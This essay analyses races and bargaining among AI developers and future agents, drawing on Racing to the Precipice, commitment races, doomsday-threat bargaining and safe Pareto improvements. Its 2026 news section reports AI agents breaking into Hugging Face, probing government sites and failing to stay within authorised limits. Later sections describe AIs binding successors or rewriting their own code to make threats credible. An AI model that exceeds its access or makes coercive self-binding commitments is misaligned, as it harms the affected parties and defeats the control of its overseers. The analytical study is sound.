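If a race ends as soon as one competitor wins, there is no time for selection to correct anyone's behaviour. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range of width μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s, and a disaster is equally bad for every team.

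Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's safe victory and a disaster, like player B in Dai's game.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all n teams have chosen the same level of safety, a team that cuts its own by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it, so the cut gains it e × s / μ per unit. The cut also makes its victory more dangerous, but this matters only in the 1/n of cases in which it wins. The two effects balance at

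s = μ / (n × e)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. It becomes safer if capability matters more, because skimping on safety then does less to decide the winner.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can instead take care up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to skimp on safety and overtake it. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by e, again with a maximum of 1. The table applies both rules with μ = 1, which means that abandoning all safety makes up for the largest possible difference in capability.

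| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | Chance of disaster if all are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information about rivals' progress makes every one of these races more dangerous. Leads are usually small, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind can't take much care without risking the lead. Openness alone is therefore unlikely to make a race safer.

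The teams in the model are rational and care about avoiding disaster. Yet when there are two bitter rivals with no information, each accepts a 50% chance of catastrophe because refusing would mostly let the other win. The model assumes that teams choose once, that only the winner's safety matters and that skimping on safety always helps a team win. The race would be less dangerous if safety work also made systems more useful, or if a team could wait to see whether its rival's system failed.

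### AI developers in 2026

Real AI developers' behavior partly fits this model. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the model's rule for a leader, whose safety increases with its lead.

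OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, has since stopped work several times. During a test in July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

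Two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitor Google announced a new leading model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). Google initially restricted access, so the announcement isn't clear evidence of carelessness.

These cases are some evidence that pressure from rivals changes what companies promise, and that a company near the front can still stop when it has just seen something go wrong. The model can't capture the second effect, because it ends at the first disaster. OpenAI, by contrast, had failures it could survive and learn from, and customers and governments that might punish it for more.

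We can't tell from these cases which kind of company wins. They involve a few firms over a few months, and nobody yet knows whether OpenAI lost its position because of the pauses. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies' own accounts. Selection works on many competitors over many rounds, whereas these firms are changing their policies in response to events. If anything, the pauses suggest that firms take more care when they answer to customers and regulators, and colonists at a distant frontier, in a contest over millennia, might have neither.

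### Rounds, losses and replacements

In the betting example, the bold bettor has a 60% chance of being ahead if the contest ends after one toss, and a 36% chance if it ends after two. Boldness is therefore an advantage when a single early success decides the contest, as in the race to build the first powerful AI. Over many rounds of gains and losses, boldness nearly always ruins the bettor. A contest for distant galaxies could be of either kind, since it might consist of one launch or of thousands of hops, each of which a colony could get wrong.

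The outcome also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the bold bettor can pass two thirds of each loss on to other people. The bold bettor then loses 20% of their wealth on a losing bet, the same as the careful one, but still gains 60% on a win, compared with the careful bettor's 20%. The bold bettor can never fall behind, however long the game lasts. Competition can't make this bettor careful, because other people bear most of the losses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, careful teams suffer as much from a disaster as the team that caused it, so the disaster gives them no advantage over that team.

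Finally, a careless agent may be ruined while its type survives. Suppose 1,000 bold bettors each toss a separate coin and share their total wealth equally after every round. Their luck nearly averages out, so the group grows by close to its expected 12% a round, while a similar group of careful bettors grows by 4%. The bold group almost certainly ends up richer, even though any bold bettor playing alone would almost certainly be ruined. Colonies that send out many probes are in a similar position, because the few that succeed can replace those that fail.

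Careless newcomers may also replace the careless agents who fail. Blume and Easley discuss a model in which investors who trade on meaningless signals earn higher expected returns than rational ones. They point out that the model can't show whether such investors would survive, because it assumes a fixed supply of them. In real markets, the supply may be similarly steady if inexperienced people with the same mistaken ideas replace those who went bankrupt. Carelessness would then persist even though careless investors keep failing.

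Sharing doesn't help the bold bettors if they all bet on the same coin. Each loss would take 60% of the whole group's wealth, and the group would be ruined as surely as a bold bettor playing alone. A large group of colonies could likewise survive being reckless about engine failures, which would destroy one ship at a time, but not about a design flaw that all their ships shared. Vacuum decay would be worse still, because competition can't favor careful or careless colonies if all of them are destroyed.

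## Can agreements protect cautious agents?

Colonies that would all die in the same accident have a reason to agree on precautions, and competitors who are wasting resources on a race have a reason to agree not to race. In Dai's model, two players, A and B, race for a second galaxy. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy but would have 1 if they shared the second galaxy without racing. Both would therefore sign an agreement not to race, but each would gain by breaking it. If B keeps its promise and spends nothing, A can take the whole new galaxy by spending very little, finishing with nearly 1.5 and leaving B with 0.5.

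The agreement can hold without a court if inspections reveal cheating early enough for the other player to respond. Cheating then starts the race that both wanted to avoid, and the cheater gets 0.75 instead of the 1 it would have had by keeping its word. If cheating is hard to detect or succeeds quickly, the players need promises that bind in some other way. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove the mistrust that prevents many agreements today.

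They also expect large gains from trade between groups that want different things. Some groups may care more than others about having resources close to home or getting them soon. An impatient group and a patient one could both gain if the first took more of the nearby stars and the second more of the distant ones.

### Ninety-nine against one

An outcome can waste nothing and still put the cautious side at a disadvantage, as in Dai's button game, where the cautious player surrenders. The seventh failure Christiano lists in *The strategy-stealing assumption* involves an open threat. Suppose 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything. Christiano says the X-agents cannot copy this strategy, and he has no strong view on how serious the problem is.

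A standard way to analyse such a contest is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash worked out at about the time of his proof about Hex. It starts from a fallback, meaning what each side would get if they failed to agree. Among the outcomes that leave neither side below its fallback, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(u_X − d_X) × (u_Y − d_Y)

Here u is what a side gets from the agreement and d is its fallback. If each side values the future in proportion to its share, and the shares add up to 1, the rule gives each side its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

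| If the two sides fail to agree | X's fallback | Y's fallback | X's agreed share | Y's agreed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what it has | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| The Y-agents destroy everything with a 10% chance | 0.891 | 0.009 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| The Y-agents certainly destroy everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The Y-agents gain because the X-agents would lose 99 times as much from destruction. The X-agents could make the same threat, but they would gain nothing from it, since the fallback is already zero for both sides. Copying works for factories because a group with 99 times the resources can build 99 times as many, but a small group with a doomsday device can destroy the world as thoroughly as a large one.

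The even split also depends on treating the X-agents as a single bargainer. If they were 99 separate groups, each able to veto a deal, Nash's rule for many parties would maximise x⁹⁹ × (1 − x), where x is the share that goes to value X, and they would keep 99%. It would be odd if the majority could protect its share just by splitting into more parties, so the rule is probably better as a guide to how much fallbacks matter than as a forecast. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for rules that give threats less influence over the fallback, but offers only tentative options and treats the problem as open.

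### Whether anyone would believe the threat

If the X-agents refuse the demand, the Y-agents must choose between keeping 1% and having nothing. A group that cares about its share would keep the 1%, and X-agents who know this can safely refuse. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* has a milder example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it. If Bob refuses and the two will never meet again, Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button and gain nothing.

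Threateners can get around this. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. He also rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt its target more than it hurts the threatener.

The second method wouldn't help the Y-agents much, because a reputation for carrying out threats is useless once the world is gone. The first would suit them better, since they could build a device that goes off automatically if they aren't paid. They could also manipulate risk by starting a process that has a 1% chance each day of destroying everything, and offering to stop it if paid. Each day would reduce the X-agents' expected share by about one percentage point, but the Y-agents' by only a hundredth of a point. A group that expects its rivals to eliminate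 it anyway has even less to lose.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

### Committing before thinking

An automatic device helps the Y-agents only if they build it before the X-agents have bound themselves never to pay. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this gives both sides a reason to commit as early as possible. His argument is about agents that care only about consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry about their reputation. When two of them meet, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

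The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

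If the first driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the second can swerve and get 1 or drive on and get −9. So the second swerves, and the first gets 5. But if both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, both get −9.

Suppose that if both drivers wait to learn more, both will swerve. Deciding whether to commit early is then another game of Chicken with the same payoffs. Committing has the higher expected payoff if the other driver has less than a one in six chance of committing too. A group known for thinking carefully before it acts is an ideal opponent for a hasty one, because it is unlikely to have committed already. Reflection is a disadvantage here even if it takes no resources and the reflective group could have committed just as easily.

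Kokotajlo adds that who is "first" depends on what each agent has learned about its rival when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that studies its rival closely discovers the rival's commitments and has to adapt to them, while an ignorant agent is under no such pressure. So the usual advice to find out more before acting can be bad in this kind of contest.

Agents can also end up in conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they are locked into war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example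 in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns only afterwards that the other has done the same.

People rarely fight like this, but Kokotajlo doesn't find that very reassuring, because an AI system could bind itself just by changing its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it. He isn't certain the problem is large, though a year after writing the essay he called it one of the most important things to think about.

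### Refusing to pay

One reply is that cautious agents should never reward threats. If the Y-agents know that the X-agents will never give in, a doomsday device can only hurt the Y-agents, so they have no reason to build one.

This works only if the X-agents settle on their policy and make it known before the Y-agents commit, and if the Y-agents respond to incentives. Once the device exists, giving in leaves the X-agents with a 50% share, while refusing leaves them with 99% if the threat is a bluff. If they care only about their expected share and expect no further threats, they should refuse as long as the chance that the device goes off is below about 49%. A group that cares strongly about survival would give in at a much lower chance, which makes it a more attractive target.

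The X-agents also need a clear idea of what counts as a threat. Telling the Y-agents to stop building the device or face an attack is also a threat. The X-agents would say they are only defending what everyone already has, but this assumes an agreed starting point, which Kokotajlo's two AIs lacked.

A softer policy is to accept an excessive demand only some of the time. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $9, the responder can accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. The demand is then worth less than $5 on average, so the proposer would have done better by asking for $5. If the demand is only a little too high, the responder accepts most of the time, so honest disagreements about fairness seldom end in conflict.

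The softer policy is much less useful against the Y-agents. They already have 1% and are demanding 50%, so the X-agents could accept at most 2% of the time without making the threat profitable. Accepting so rarely is almost the same as always refusing. Even a modest disagreement is dangerous if failing to agree means destruction, because someone who thinks half is fair would refuse a demand for 55% about 9% of the time.

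### Conditional promises

Another reply is to make every commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. An AI could demand 60% unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand, in which case both would return to negotiation. This works only if agents can read each other's commitments before those commitments take effect. A compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it would help, if somebody could enforce the delay.

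The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that conditional promises are enough. An AI might reason that a rival who sees it will back down from a clash will make a high demand and wait. The AI would then prefer to commit unconditionally. Conditional promises are more dependable when both sides agree on which outcome is better, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can promise to cooperate only if the other makes the same promise. In Chicken, each driver may expect to win, and a driver who expects to get 5 has no reason to accept an agreement that gives each driver 3.

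### Making the collision less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, however the original contest would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a trusted commission decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Having an army is always better, so both commissions will raise one. If both demand the desert, there will be a terrible war.

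The parliaments can forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert before, both still demand it, but the result is a harmless dispute. Neither parliament has to predict what its commission will do.

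This works only if each parliament can see the other's instructions, make its own conditional on them and be sure that both commissions will obey. The commissions must also avoid options that are always worse than another option, and make corresponding choices in games with the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can verify after the fact, which may be too late for a promise not to launch probes.

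Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to Chicken. They give the second driver an extra option, conceding, which yields 8 to the first driver and 0 to the second. The second driver would never normally choose it, but the drivers can agree to use it together with a payment from one to the other. They then play a symbolic version of Chicken and carry out whatever its result requires, with these payoffs:

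| | Second driver "dares" | Second driver "swerves" |
|---|---|---|
| First driver "dares" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver "swerves" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5. A driver should still dare only if the probability that the other driver dares is below 1/6, so the agreement gives neither driver a reason to behave differently. If both dare, they now crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

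The driver who gives way gets 3 instead of 1, but the bolder driver still gets 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an advantage that such improvements preserve each side's bargaining power, because neither side has to give anything up by joining. But a cautious agent that would have surrendered to a bully still does, so the improvement reduces the damage from conflict without restoring the share the agent loses by yielding.

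*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses renegotiation instead. Each agent keeps its original strategy but agrees to switch to an outcome that is better for both if the result is conflict and the other agent has also agreed to renegotiate. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs make incompatible demands, and without renegotiation one of them would trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device. According to the Center, under certain assumptions the method can ensure that no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

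Schemes that make conflict less harmful may lead agents to demand more. The Center expects others to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it considers the exact form of this condition an open question. Agents may also accidentally rule out these schemes by binding themselves before considering them. Some versions require an outside party. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that almost any game whose total payoff isn't fixed can be improved if the players can make contracts with such a party, but there may be no outside party in a contest for everything within reach.

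### Bargaining with locusts

All of these methods depend on both parties being able to gain from cooperating. Suppose two equally strong sides could fight a war that destroys 20% of all resources and leaves the winner with the other 80%. A paperclip maximiser and its rival would each expect 40% from the war, so both would prefer to divide everything equally and each get 50%.

A locust may count the 20% burned in the war as a success. It then expects 0.5 × 80% + 20%, or 60%, from fighting, and will accept no less in a peace agreement. Its rival still expects 40%. Because the locust values the waste, the two expected payoffs add up to 100%, which makes the contest unit-sum. The Nash solution therefore gives the locust 60%, and neither side gains anything by agreeing.

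Locusts might still trade if they cared about when, where or how reliably they consumed. If a locust valued burning a nearby galaxy today ten times as much as burning a distant one in a billion years, it would give up its claim to nine distant galaxies for one nearby. A locust that disliked risk might accept less than 60% to avoid a war it could lose. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from trade between groups that value every additional unit of resources equally, whenever they get it, unless some use of those resources would satisfy both groups. That exception doesn't apply when one group wants to preserve a galaxy and the other wants to burn it.

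Even a good bargain with a locust would need strong protection, because once the locust had consumed its own share, it would want the rest. It would keep the agreement only if its rival could defend the border or if the locust could not break its promise.

### Giving careless agents time to think

An agent that is merely careless has much more to gain from an agreement. The expansion of the universe puts very few resources out of reach in a century, so a pause that binds everyone would let the agent find out whether it would regret its plans while losing almost nothing.

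The careless agent has to think long enough to see this, though a serious offer from its rivals might prompt it to. It also has to believe that the others will wait. A pause favors some groups over others if one is growing faster than another or is about to lose a technological lead. The leader might refuse to stop unless the agreement guaranteed its share, so the parties may have to divide the stars before they decide what to do with them.

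In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano suggests that groups could also buy time by pooling their resources for a future lottery. People could then become wiser and bargain about how to use the universe before they know who will win. If ten equal groups took part, each would have a 90% chance of losing, so all would have good reason to agree that the winner must set aside something for what the losers care about most. They could also divide the resources equally and let a vote overrule certain uses. Christiano thinks many such arrangements work much better among people who trust one another or expect to want similar things.

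A locust might also join a pause, but only to keep the others at home while it prepared to leave. The agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect a secret launch, even if most members had signed in good faith.

### When the majority enforces the rules

A majority that can't bargain with a reckless minority may still be able to disarm it. If the X-agents remove the doomsday device, the fallback returns to 99 and 1, and the Y-agents lose their bargaining leverage. The X-agents stand to lose 49 percentage points, so spending a whole point on inspection would be well worth it. But if they consist of 99 equal groups, each stands to lose only about half a point. No group would spend a whole point by itself, so the groups would have to split it.

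The majority would also have to act early, because trying to seize a working device might set it off. It couldn't wait for a threat, and would have to inspect everyone who might be building one of these devices, including people who never meant any harm.

A rule against doomsday devices is fairly narrow, since groups could still compete for wealth, territory and followers. The majority could choose between possible rules using a method from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which can sometimes show that one game is better than another without predicting how the players will play either.

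A rule against launching before an agreed date would be nearly as narrow. But a ban on locusts, or a cap on their growth, determines which values may gain influence at all, so it limits competition in the full sense. Even the rule against doomsday devices could end up limiting competition this way if small groups became able to build one in secret. The majority would then need to watch everyone and remain stronger than any possible opponent, which would effectively make it a singleton.

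The majority might also use its power for other purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, people could ban things that they don't care much about but that a minority values highly. The cautious agents may also be the minority. If 99% of agents wanted to launch immediately and 1% wanted to wait, the 99% would have the same power of enforcement.
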